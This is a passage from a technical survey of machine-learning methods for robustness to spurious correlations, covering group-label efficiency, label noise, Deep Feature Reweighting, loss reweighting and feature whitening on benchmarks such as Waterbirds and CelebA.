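The $n/p$ rule applies when every example in the balanced set needs a human label. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, use the human labels to train a predictor of the spurious feature instead, and the predictor labels everything else. They start with a training set that has only class labels and a much smaller set that also has group labels. The method then works as follows:

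1. Train a network to predict the spurious feature, such as gender in CelebA, using half of the group-labelled examples and part of the training set. On an example with a human label, the network learns from that label. On one without, it learns from its own current guess, called a pseudo-label, but only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The other half of the group-labelled examples is used to check the predictor.
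2. Use the predictor to label the part of the training set that it did not train on. Repeat both steps with different parts until every training example has a pseudo-label.
3. Train the final classifier with Group DRO on the pseudo-labelled training set, using the human-labelled examples for model selection.

The predictor's loss in the first step is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(x),a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\max \hat p(x)\ge\tau_g\}\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(x),\hat a)\big]$$

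where $\hat p(x)$ contains the predicted probabilities for each value of the feature, $a$ is the human label, $\hat a$ is the network's own guess and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The threshold $\tau_g$ depends on the group $g$ that the class label and the guess imply.

Nam and colleagues took the group-labelled examples from the validation sets and repeated the experiment with fewer of them. The table compares their method's worst-group accuracy with that of Just Train Twice, which uses the group labels only for model selection.

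| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds labels | Spread Spurious Attribute | Just Train Twice | CelebA labels | Spread Spurious Attribute | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 89.0% | 86.7% | 19,867 | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 240 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 3,973 | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 120 | 88.9% | 86.9% | 1,987 | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 60 | 87.1% | 76.0% | 993 | 86.7% | 82.2% |

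On CelebA, Group DRO reached 88.5% with all 182,637 training and validation labels. The method came within two points of that with 993 labels, about 0.5% as many, and matched it with 1,987. On text, the method's worst-group accuracy with 5% of the validation labels was also close to that of Group DRO with all the labels: 76.5% versus 76.6% on MultiNLI, and 69.5% versus 69.1% on the 16-group version of CivilComments.

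The 60 labelled Waterbirds images came from the balanced validation set and included about seven waterbirds on land, which makes the result less impressive. CelebA is the better test because its validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set. Its 993 labelled images included only eight blond men, and the predictor trained on four of them.

Each group needs its own confidence threshold. With a single threshold, the predictor becomes confident about the common groups first and then trains on its own guesses about them, which makes it even more likely to guess the common answer. Nam and colleagues instead fix the threshold for the rarest group, count how many of its examples pass, and raise the other thresholds until no group has more passing examples than that.

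In the CelebA experiment with 993 labels, a single threshold accepted 105,154 images, of which the predictor classed 712 (0.7%) as blond men. With separate thresholds, the predictor trained on 2,426 images, 716 (30%) of them in that group. It got the gender right for 75.7% of blond men, compared with 67.8% with a single threshold and 68.7% with human labels alone, so pseudo-labels with a single threshold did not help.

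Separate thresholds made the predictor less accurate on the common groups. Its accuracy on blond women fell from 98.4% to 92.7%. If these rates hold across the training set, the predictor labels about 1,050 of the 1,387 blond men correctly, but it also labels about 1,670 blond women as men. Fewer than four in ten of the images labelled "blond man" would show a man. That share is still useful to Group DRO, because men make up less than 6% of the blond people in the training set.

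A network pretrained on a large collection of images may need even fewer labels. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) had people label ten images from each group, or 40 in total. They ran these images through a pretrained network and averaged the network's features for each value of the spurious feature. They then gave every other image the value with the closest average, without any training.

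These labels were enough for a simple form of last-layer retraining. Nadir and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on the frozen features, giving more weight to examples from rare predicted groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.1% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 35.6% to 71.0% on a subset of CheXpert. The CheXpert task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the spurious feature is the presence of any medical device. The full SpurCon method, which also trains a small network on top of the frozen features, reached 87.1% on Waterbirds and 73.0% on the CheXpert subset.

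The figure of 40 labels does not include the images someone must look through to find suitable ones. In the CheXpert subset, only 1.3% of the scans without a finding show a device, and 4.1% of the scans with a collapsed lung show no device. Under the $n/p$ rule, someone without device labels would have to look through about 1,030 scans to find ten from each group.

Predicted labels can also be inaccurate in the rare groups, where they matter most. On CheXpert, the predictor ranked a scan with a device above one without in 97.3% of pairs. But it put only 307 training and validation scans in the group with a collapsed lung and no device, which actually has 690, so at least 383 of those 690 were mislabelled. An engineer who relies on predicted labels should check their accuracy in each group, which again takes some human labels from the rare groups.

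Other methods may need a larger share of the labels. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) condenses a training set into a small synthetic one while trying to treat demographic groups equally. When the researchers hid most of the group labels and inferred the missing ones by clustering, accuracy fell and bias rose, especially when fewer than 25% of the labels were known.

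### Choosing which examples to label

When people label randomly chosen examples, most of the labels go to the common groups. Active learning instead uses the network to choose which examples people label next, usually those it is least certain about. This can fail when there is a spurious feature, because a network that relies on the background may confidently misclassify a waterbird on land, and its uncertainty would then give no reason to select that image for labelling.

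Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, avoid this problem by using each example's source, such as the camera, country or hospital it came from. They average the network's uncertainty over all the unlabelled examples from each source, then request labels mainly for examples from the source with the highest average. A source with many unfamiliar examples can have a high average even if the network is wrongly confident about some of them.

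One test of choosing images by source used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the colour usually goes with the label. One of four sources contained all the digits with the unusual colour, which made up 10% of the pool. Choosing by source needed 106 labels to reach a worst-group accuracy of 70%, compared with 360 for taking equal numbers from every source and 736 for choosing the most uncertain individual images. Random choice never reached 60%. On images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, choosing by source needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, compared with 464 for taking equal numbers from every source.

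These were class labels, because the study assumes that the images start out unlabelled. The same idea should work for group labels, because finding examples of a rare group takes a tenth as many labels in a source where the group is ten times as common. In the study, the advantage shrank when each source contained both usual and unusual examples. It was also small on CelebA, where Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues think that hair colour is easier to learn than gender, so the network needs fewer unusual examples.

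*Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) also chooses examples without using group labels. The researchers did not tune settings, because repeating the tuning during active learning uses a lot of resources. They therefore needed no group-labelled validation set, but they still had to know which test examples broke the usual link between the spurious feature and the class to measure accuracy on them.

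Where a spuriosity ranking already exists, the labeller can simply start with the lowest-ranked images.

### What labelling errors do

Even a small rate of labelling errors can fill a rare group with mislabelled examples from larger groups. Suppose that 5% of the gender labels on the 3,056 blond images in the CelebA validation set are wrong. About 173 of the 182 men keep the right label, but 144 of the 2,874 women are labelled as men. The "blond men" group is then only 55% men. With 10% errors, it is 36% men.

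Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse this for last-layer retraining. They assume two equally common classes, each with one minority group that makes up a share $\pi$ of all the data. If each label for the spurious feature is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a minority group appears to have the share

$$\pi_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)$$

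The first term counts real members with the right label, and the second counts majority-group members with the wrong one. If $\pi$ is 2% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the apparent share is 1.9% + 2.4% = 4.3%, so more than half of the apparent group doesn't belong there. Balancing the data by these labels makes each real minority group about 11% of the data instead of 25%. When half the labels are wrong, balancing has no effect, so retraining does no better than it would on the unbalanced data.

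Experiments by Stromberg and colleagues support this. They randomly flipped a share of the labels for the spurious feature, used the resulting labels to cut every group to the size of the smallest, and refitted the last layer. The final column gives the worst-group accuracy of their method, which fits the last layer without any group labels.

| Dataset | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | Without group labels |
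|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| ColoredMNIST | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 81.6% |

Errors in the group labels made no difference on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds in the validation set are already balanced. They made little difference on CivilComments, where the spurious feature is only weakly linked to the class. On MultiNLI, a 10% error rate removed essentially all the benefit of the group labels. Giving more weight to the rare groups, instead of discarding examples from the common ones, did not make retraining much more robust to these errors.

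Stromberg and colleagues conclude that it is best to ignore group labels when their quality is in doubt. Their method first fits a deliberately crude last layer, then treats the misclassified examples as the minority and gives them more weight in a second fit. They say it beats methods that use group labels once 5% of the labels are wrong, but on CelebA and MultiNLI the results at 5% are roughly level. The advantage is clear from about 10% on those two datasets, and only at a higher error rate on ColoredMNIST. When the labels are accurate, ignoring them lowers performance by 2.6 points on CelebA and by 4 to 6 points on MultiNLI.

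Real error rates could well be high enough for this to matter, since Oikarinen and colleagues found a 13% error rate among crowd workers. But Stromberg and colleagues still used clean group labels for half of the validation set to tune every method, including their own. For CelebA, that half contains almost 10,000 images. They describe tuning without such a set as an open problem.

Fixing the labels may be better than ignoring them. In the CelebA example with 5% errors, a second person could recheck just the 317 images labelled as blond men. If that person also makes 5% errors, independently of the first, about 164 men and 7 women remain. This recheck adds about 10% more labels and raises the share of men in the group from 55% to 96%. It helps less if both people mislabel the same ambiguous photographs.

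Averaging also reduces the effect of errors. Nadir and colleagues corrupted labels in ISIC 2020, a skin-cancer dataset in which the spurious feature is a ruler in the photograph. With 10% of the hand-made labels corrupted, worst-group accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 65.0% for the original labels, because most examples in each average were still labelled correctly. Corrupting 10% of the predicted labels instead reduced it to 60.8%. With 20% corrupted, accuracy was 58.9% for hand-made labels and 54.7% for predicted ones. Results varied by about four points between runs, and the smallest test group has only 27 images, so the differences at 10% could be due to chance.

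Methods that infer the minority group from a network's mistakes are vulnerable to errors in the class labels. If someone has labelled a blond woman as not blond, a network that correctly predicts "blond" appears to have made a mistake, and the method gives the mislabelled example extra weight. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that even a few wrong labels can badly damage two-stage methods like theirs.

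*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) corrects class labels before last-layer retraining, using the labels of examples whose internal features are most similar. The method needs those features to be reliable, so it assumes that the network itself was trained on clean data. It treats the groups as unknown, so it does not correct wrong group labels.

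A small set of examples with accurate group labels can reduce the harm from wrong class labels on the other examples. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to decide how much weight to give each of the other examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of those other examples had wrong class labels. The researchers therefore recommend spending a limited budget on the quality of the group-labelled set.

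### Features that need an expert, or that people may not label

In medicine, specialists may have to mark the examples as well as judge the network's features. Nadir and colleagues consider marking everything by hand impractical at scale. Without device labels, a radiologist would have to read about 10,300 scans from their CheXpert subset to find 100 in each group. At 45 seconds per scan, the pace of the Salient ImageNet crowd workers, this would take about 130 hours.

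Existing records can save this work, but they may not describe the right feature. Nadir and colleagues used CheXpert's existing column for medical devices. That column covers devices of every kind, whereas the cue for a treated collapsed lung is specifically the chest drain. Balancing by that column may still let a network rely on the drain, because scans with other devices could fill the "device" group among patients without a collapsed lung.

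Recording some attributes is hard to justify even when they are easy to see. LaBonte and colleagues list privacy, fairness and cost among the reasons why group labels may be unavailable. The law can also restrict such labels. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

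This creates a conflict, because a developer who can't record ethnicity can't directly measure whether a classifier works equally well for each ethnic group. Predicting the attribute from a few labels doesn't resolve the conflict. In the CelebA experiment, Nam and colleagues needed only 993 human labels, but the predictor then assigned a gender to all 162,770 training images. If the attribute were religion or ethnicity, the method would create a sensitive record for every person in the dataset, and many of those records would be wrong.

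Stromberg and colleagues' method is less intrusive because it marks each example only as minority or majority, without identifying the attribute. It still needs the sensitive labels for model selection. They suggest that a limited amount of private information might be enough to improve on methods that use none. One way to limit it would be to ask a small group of volunteers for the attribute and use their answers only for validation, but the $n/p$ rule still applies. If the rarest group makes up 1% of the volunteers, 1,000 volunteers would supply about ten examples from that group, and each one would change the group's measured accuracy by ten points.

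## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) uses the group labels on a held-out set to build balanced sets of examples, and then to choose the one setting that needs tuning.

### The procedure

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the whole training set, without balancing and without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the image benchmarks, and BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, for the text benchmarks.
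2. Discard the last layer. Run the held-out examples through the feature extractor once and save their features. Standardise each feature, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reweighting set.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.
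5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

If $B_k$ is the balanced set in draw $k$, the fit in step 4 is

$$(\hat W_k,\hat b_k)=\arg\min_{W,b}\;\sum_{i\in B_k}\ell\big(Wz_i+b,\;y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{c,j}|W_{c,j}|,\qquad z_i=\frac{e(x_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $z_i$ contains the standardised features of example $i$, ℓ is the cross-entropy and λ is the strength of the penalty. The final layer uses $\hat W=\frac{1}{10}\sum_k\hat W_k$ and the same average for $b$. Because the layer is linear, averaging the weights gives the same class scores as averaging the scores of ten separate classifiers.

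The only setting to tune is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fitted the last layer on one half with each of seven values of λ, and kept the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the layer on the whole validation set. In CivilComments, where a comment can belong to several groups, they assigned each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

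The L1 penalty matters because balanced sets are small. The balanced Waterbirds set has 532 images, but ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Many different last layers can therefore fit those images perfectly, some by relying on chance patterns. The penalty favours a layer that uses only a few features.

### Evidence that the network has learned the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks trained on Waterbirds on images of the same birds against a plain grey background, to check whether the frozen features contain enough information about the core feature.

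| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% (the standard dataset) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the standard dataset and the one trained without any images of waterbirds on land both recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on images without backgrounds. They had learned to tell the birds apart, but the background could outweigh the bird in the final score.

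The class scores support this explanation. The score for a normal photograph was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Giving the background less weight in the last layer can therefore correct the prediction without changing how the network recognises birds. The effect also appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% with the birds removed.

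Accuracy on a grey background isn't conclusive, because a network may treat an empty background as evidence for one of the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues point out this problem in a second experiment. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which determines the label, shows something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress. They fitted a new last layer on balanced data and measured how well it recognised the bottom half from the frozen features. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

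When the top half always matched, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer still did well when the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or trucks. A control experiment makes the good results less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, which gave it no reason to learn anything about clothes. A new last layer on its features still recognised the clothes with 92.1% accuracy, about the same as with the network trained on the full images. Training on the full images clearly helped only when both halves showed digits, with 99% accuracy compared with 92%.

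On coloured digits, the recovery depends on the strength of the spurious link. Each of the five classes had its own usual colour, and the network was small and not pretrained. When colour and class were unrelated, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Training digits with the usual colour | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
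| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

DFR therefore recovers nearly everything when the spurious feature matches the label in up to 95% of training examples, the level in Waterbirds, but it recovers less when the training data contains almost no counterexamples or none.

On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining also provides many of the features that the last layer uses. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Without ImageNet pretraining, the 4,795 training images were too few to learn good features, and DFR reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR did better without pretraining (85.0%) than with ImageNet features alone (73.1%). The good results on Waterbirds may therefore not carry over to a small dataset of images that look very different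 from the photographs in ImageNet, such as medical scans.

### Results in 2022

The table gives the original results of Kirichenko and colleagues, with the CivilComments scores on the 16-group version.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: Group DRO | Mean: ordinary | Mean: DFR | Mean: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
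| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 to 41.4 points and lowered mean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The drop in mean accuracy on CelebA is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists DFR's mean accuracy there as 89.6%. Some loss is unsurprising, because the common groups dominate the mean and the spurious feature helps to classify them. The loss matters if the classifier is used on the same mix of images as in training.

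DFR roughly matched Group DRO on three of the datasets and scored 3 points lower on MultiNLI. Across the training and validation sets combined, Group DRO needs 3.5 (MultiNLI) to 9.2 (CelebA) times as many group labels as DFR.

The comparison somewhat favours DFR, which fits its last layer on the validation examples, whereas Group DRO uses them only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has 56, so DFR had many more of the examples that matter most. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a version of DFR that uses exactly the same data and labels as Group DRO. It matched Group DRO on CelebA but trailed it by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CivilComments and 4.7 on MultiNLI. They reply that anyone who has group labels on a validation set should use them for fitting as well as tuning. This seems right, since the labels are the expensive part.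 With the same labels, Spread Spurious Attribute beat DFR by 1.5 points on CelebA and 1.9 on MultiNLI but trailed it by 3.9 on Waterbirds, and it requires training several networks.

DFR is also less sensitive than other methods to how the engineer first trains the network. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, regularisation, batch size and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before refitting, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The initially lowest-scoring network reached 88.0%, and the initially highest-scoring one reached 89.5%. An engineer who rejected networks for poor worst-group accuracy before refitting could therefore discard good features. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting a balanced last layer to every saved version of a network before comparing the versions.

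Hill and colleagues still describe DFR as the best-performing last-layer retraining method. They expect its worst-group accuracy to be an upper limit for last-layer methods that use no group labels.

### Which choices matter

An engineer could fit the last layer on a balanced part of the training set instead of a separate reweighting set. This works less well because the feature extractor was trained on the same examples. It may have memorised the few waterbirds on land, which would make their features different from those of new waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the minority groups when they trained the feature extractor, then using those groups to fit the last layer. This version uses the same data as Group DRO.

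| Last layer fitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training examples, all seen by the extractor | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Balanced training examples, minority groups withheld from the extractor | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Balanced validation examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

On CelebA, a balanced subset of the training set can have 5,548 images, compared with 728 from the validation set. Retraining the last layer on the larger set still gave a result 7.6 points worse when the extractor had already been trained on those images. Withholding the minority groups from the extractor's training removed this disadvantage completely on CelebA and mostly on CivilComments.

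The middle row is further evidence that ordinary training teaches core features. Without the minority groups, the CivilComments training data contained only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that don't. The network's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 66.5%.

**Subsampling or reweighting.** An engineer can keep every example from the common groups instead of discarding some, and draw from all groups equally often during fitting. This repeats the rare examples many times, which on average is equivalent to giving them more weight in the loss. On the validation sets, this method gave 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. The difference is small on Waterbirds because its validation set is already fairly balanced.

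The two procedures also optimised the last layer differently, so subsampling may not account for the whole gap. Without the L1 penalty, DFR still reached 86.0% on CelebA, so the penalty explains little of the 20-point difference there. On Waterbirds, DFR without the penalty scored 87.7%, slightly below balanced sampling, so the advantage of subsampling is in doubt there.

Equal group sizes aren't always the best target either. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups in the held-out set approached equal size. They cite earlier work that found the best mix for this dataset has more examples from the majority groups.

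The L1 penalty added 5.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA. Averaging several fits also helped, mainly on CelebA, where a single fit gave 85% and an average of three gave 88.6%. Averaging more than three fits improved results little further.

Averaging requires a little extra labelling, since it needs spare examples from the common groups. Someone who labels only enough CelebA images for one balanced set will have 182 non-blond men and 182 non-blond women, so every draw will reuse them. Three separate draws would need about 730 more labelled non-blond images, on top of the roughly 3,430 labels for a single set.

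**One layer or several.** Retraining more of the network on the balanced validation set did not help.

| Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Whole network, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |

A few hundred images are enough to fit one linear layer but not a whole network. The method in the last row does not use the ordinary training set, which is larger but unbalanced and needs no group labels. Training the feature extractor on that set, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, therefore added about 4 points on each dataset.

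### Altered images in place of group labels

If a program can change the spurious feature in an image, nobody needs to label which images contain it. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. Its creators had cut out the objects and pasted them onto random backgrounds, which breaks the link between background and class.

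Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for the nine classes. When they fitted it on the original images, accuracy was 92% for objects on black backgrounds and 86% for objects on random backgrounds. Fitting it on images with random backgrounds, either alone or mixed with an equal number of originals, improved accuracy on both tests and on objects pasted onto paintings. The next table gives two more direct measures of how much the background matters.

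| Images used to fit the last layer | Prediction unchanged when the background changes | Prediction matches the background's class instead of the object's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Random backgrounds | 92.4% | 11.2% |
| Both | 93.1% | 11.7% |

These changes are modest, and the new layer still predicted the background's class for more than one image in ten. The method also shifts most of the human work to other tasks. Someone still has to suspect that the model relies on the background, and the method needs an outline of the object in every image it alters.

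Reducing a network's reliance on texture takes even less human work. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture where people classify by shape, so they may label a cat shape with elephant skin as an elephant. Stylised ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which a style-transfer program has replaced the original textures with those of paintings. It requires no new labels or outlines. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

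| Network | Images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| New last layer | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| New last layer | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network trained | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Fitting only the last layer on both sets of images produced most of the increase in shape bias that came from training the whole network on them, but little of the improvement on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. Fitting it on stylised images alone gave a shape bias far below the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on them. Changing the weights on existing features can therefore reduce the preference for texture, but a large reduction requires new features. The fitting took only minutes, even with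 1.2 million stylised images.

### How much weight the rare examples need

Subsampling discards most of the labelled data. The usual alternative keeps every example and multiplies the loss on the rare ones by the ratio of common to rare examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this ratio is too small a weight when the last layer has few examples per feature.

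Their analysis covers two classes instead of groups. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, that the layer minimises squared error, and that there are more examples than features. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and let $\delta=d/n$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error rate is

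$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio. The second is close to zero when examples far outnumber features and grows as examples become scarce. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the weight should be 7 instead of 4.

The formula holds only if $\delta<2\pi_+$, meaning that there are fewer features than twice the number of rare examples. A balanced set has twice as many examples as the rare class, so the condition is that the balanced set has more examples than features. Beyond that limit, no weight can make the two error rates equal, and the rare class always has the higher one.

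Within the limit, weighting gives lower error than subsampling in this model because it uses all the data. Suppose again that the rare class makes up 20% of the data, there are five examples per feature, and the two class centres are four standard deviations apart. The formulas give an error rate for both classes of 5.5% with the optimal weight and 9.1% with subsampling, compared with 2.3% if data were unlimited.

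This seems to conflict with the CelebA result, where subsampling beat balanced sampling by 20 points. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men, so if every feature counts, the dataset is far outside the range where the formula applies. Averaging ten random subsets also lets DFR use some of the data that a single subset discards. Neither study compares the optimal weight with the full DFR procedure on groups, so the disagreement is unresolved.

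The number of informative features matters a lot. Stromberg and colleagues found that most of the last layer's inputs carry little information, so they replaced $d$ with an effective dimension, the number of principal components that capture 99% of the variance. The effective dimension was 3 for classifying straight hair in CelebA and 2 for telling trucks from aeroplanes.

They then refitted the last layer on samples of different sizes. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 for straight hair, compared with 3.8 from the usual ratio, and 21.5 instead of 10.1 for aeroplanes, which made up 9% of the images. On both tasks, the larger weight gave a lower error rate on the worse class. With 1,000 CelebA examples, the formula and the usual ratio give nearly the same weight, and neither weight was the best in practice.

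The correction therefore matters most when labels are very scarce. If one class has 182 examples and the other has 2,874, the numbers of blond men and blond women in the CelebA validation set, an effective dimension of 3 gives the smaller class a weight of 15.9, barely above the usual 15.8. With a dimension of 2,048, no weight would be large enough. An engineer needs a reliable estimate of the effective dimension to use the formula, but Stromberg and colleagues call their own estimation method rather heuristic.

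### Whitening the features

DFR standardises each feature separately, which doesn't remove correlations between them. If 100 standardised features rise and fall together with the background, they form a single direction with a variance of 100, while a feature unrelated to the others has a variance of 1. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that logistic regression favours high-variance directions, and they propose a way to remove this bias.

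They start from logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights:

$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot r_i}\big)+\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $r_i$ contains the features of example $i$ with their averages subtracted, $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The covariance matrix of the features can be written as $Q\Lambda Q^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are uncorrelated directions and the diagonal of Λ holds their variances $\lambda_k$. Whitening rotates the features onto these directions and divides each one by its standard deviation:

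$$t_i=\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top r_i,\qquad v=\Lambda^{1/2}Q^\top w$$

The predictions stay the same, because $w\cdot r_i=v\cdot t_i$, but in the new coordinates the penalty becomes

$$\tau\lVert w\rVert^2=\tau\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A direction with a variance of 100 can therefore influence the predictions as much as a direction with a variance of 1, at a hundredth of the penalty. If the background causes more variation than the bird, the penalty pushes the classifier to rely on the background. Setting τ to zero doesn't solve this, because when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent still tends towards the separating solution with the smallest $\lVert w\rVert$, which also favours high-variance directions. Fitting the classifier on $t_i$ with the penalty $\tau\sum_k v_k^2$ solves the problem by treating all directions alike.

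Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise in directions that hardly vary. This is worst when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before dividing, but this made no significant difference on the benchmarks.

They tested the idea on a toy problem with one core feature, one spurious feature that has five times its scale and matches the label in 90% of cases, and many noise features. They also proved which weights whitening produces when there are many examples and even more noise features. With their settings, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the spurious feature about 0.02. Without whitening, the classifier relied heavily on the spurious feature, as in Idrissi and colleagues' toy problem.

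The first test on real data used ordinary logistic regression on the training features, with balanced classes and no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with leaving them unprocessed, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising them. Standardising alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

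Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but did not change it significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds validation set in this experiment has the same imbalance as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced set contains 52 images instead of 532. This makes the test more realistic for someone with few labels. But this version of DFR uses an L2 penalty, and the original's L1 penalty added 5 points on Waterbirds. It is unclear whether whitening would also improve the original, since an L1 penalty selects individual features and whitening mixes them.

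Whitening needs no knowledge of the spurious feature, but it helps only if that feature accounts for more of the variation than the core feature does. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not meet this condition. If the core feature varies more, whitening removes an advantage the classifier should keep.

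## Retraining with few or no group labels

DFR needs group labels on a held-out set. Several other methods also refit the last layer on held-out data, but do so without group labels. They balance only the classes, give more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, or select examples on which two versions of the network disagree.

### Balancing only the classes

LaBonte and colleagues fitted a new last layer on held-out data drawn equally from each class, ignoring the spurious feature. Class labels usually exist already, so this requires no extra annotation. They also kept every setting fixed, so they needed no group labels for model selection.

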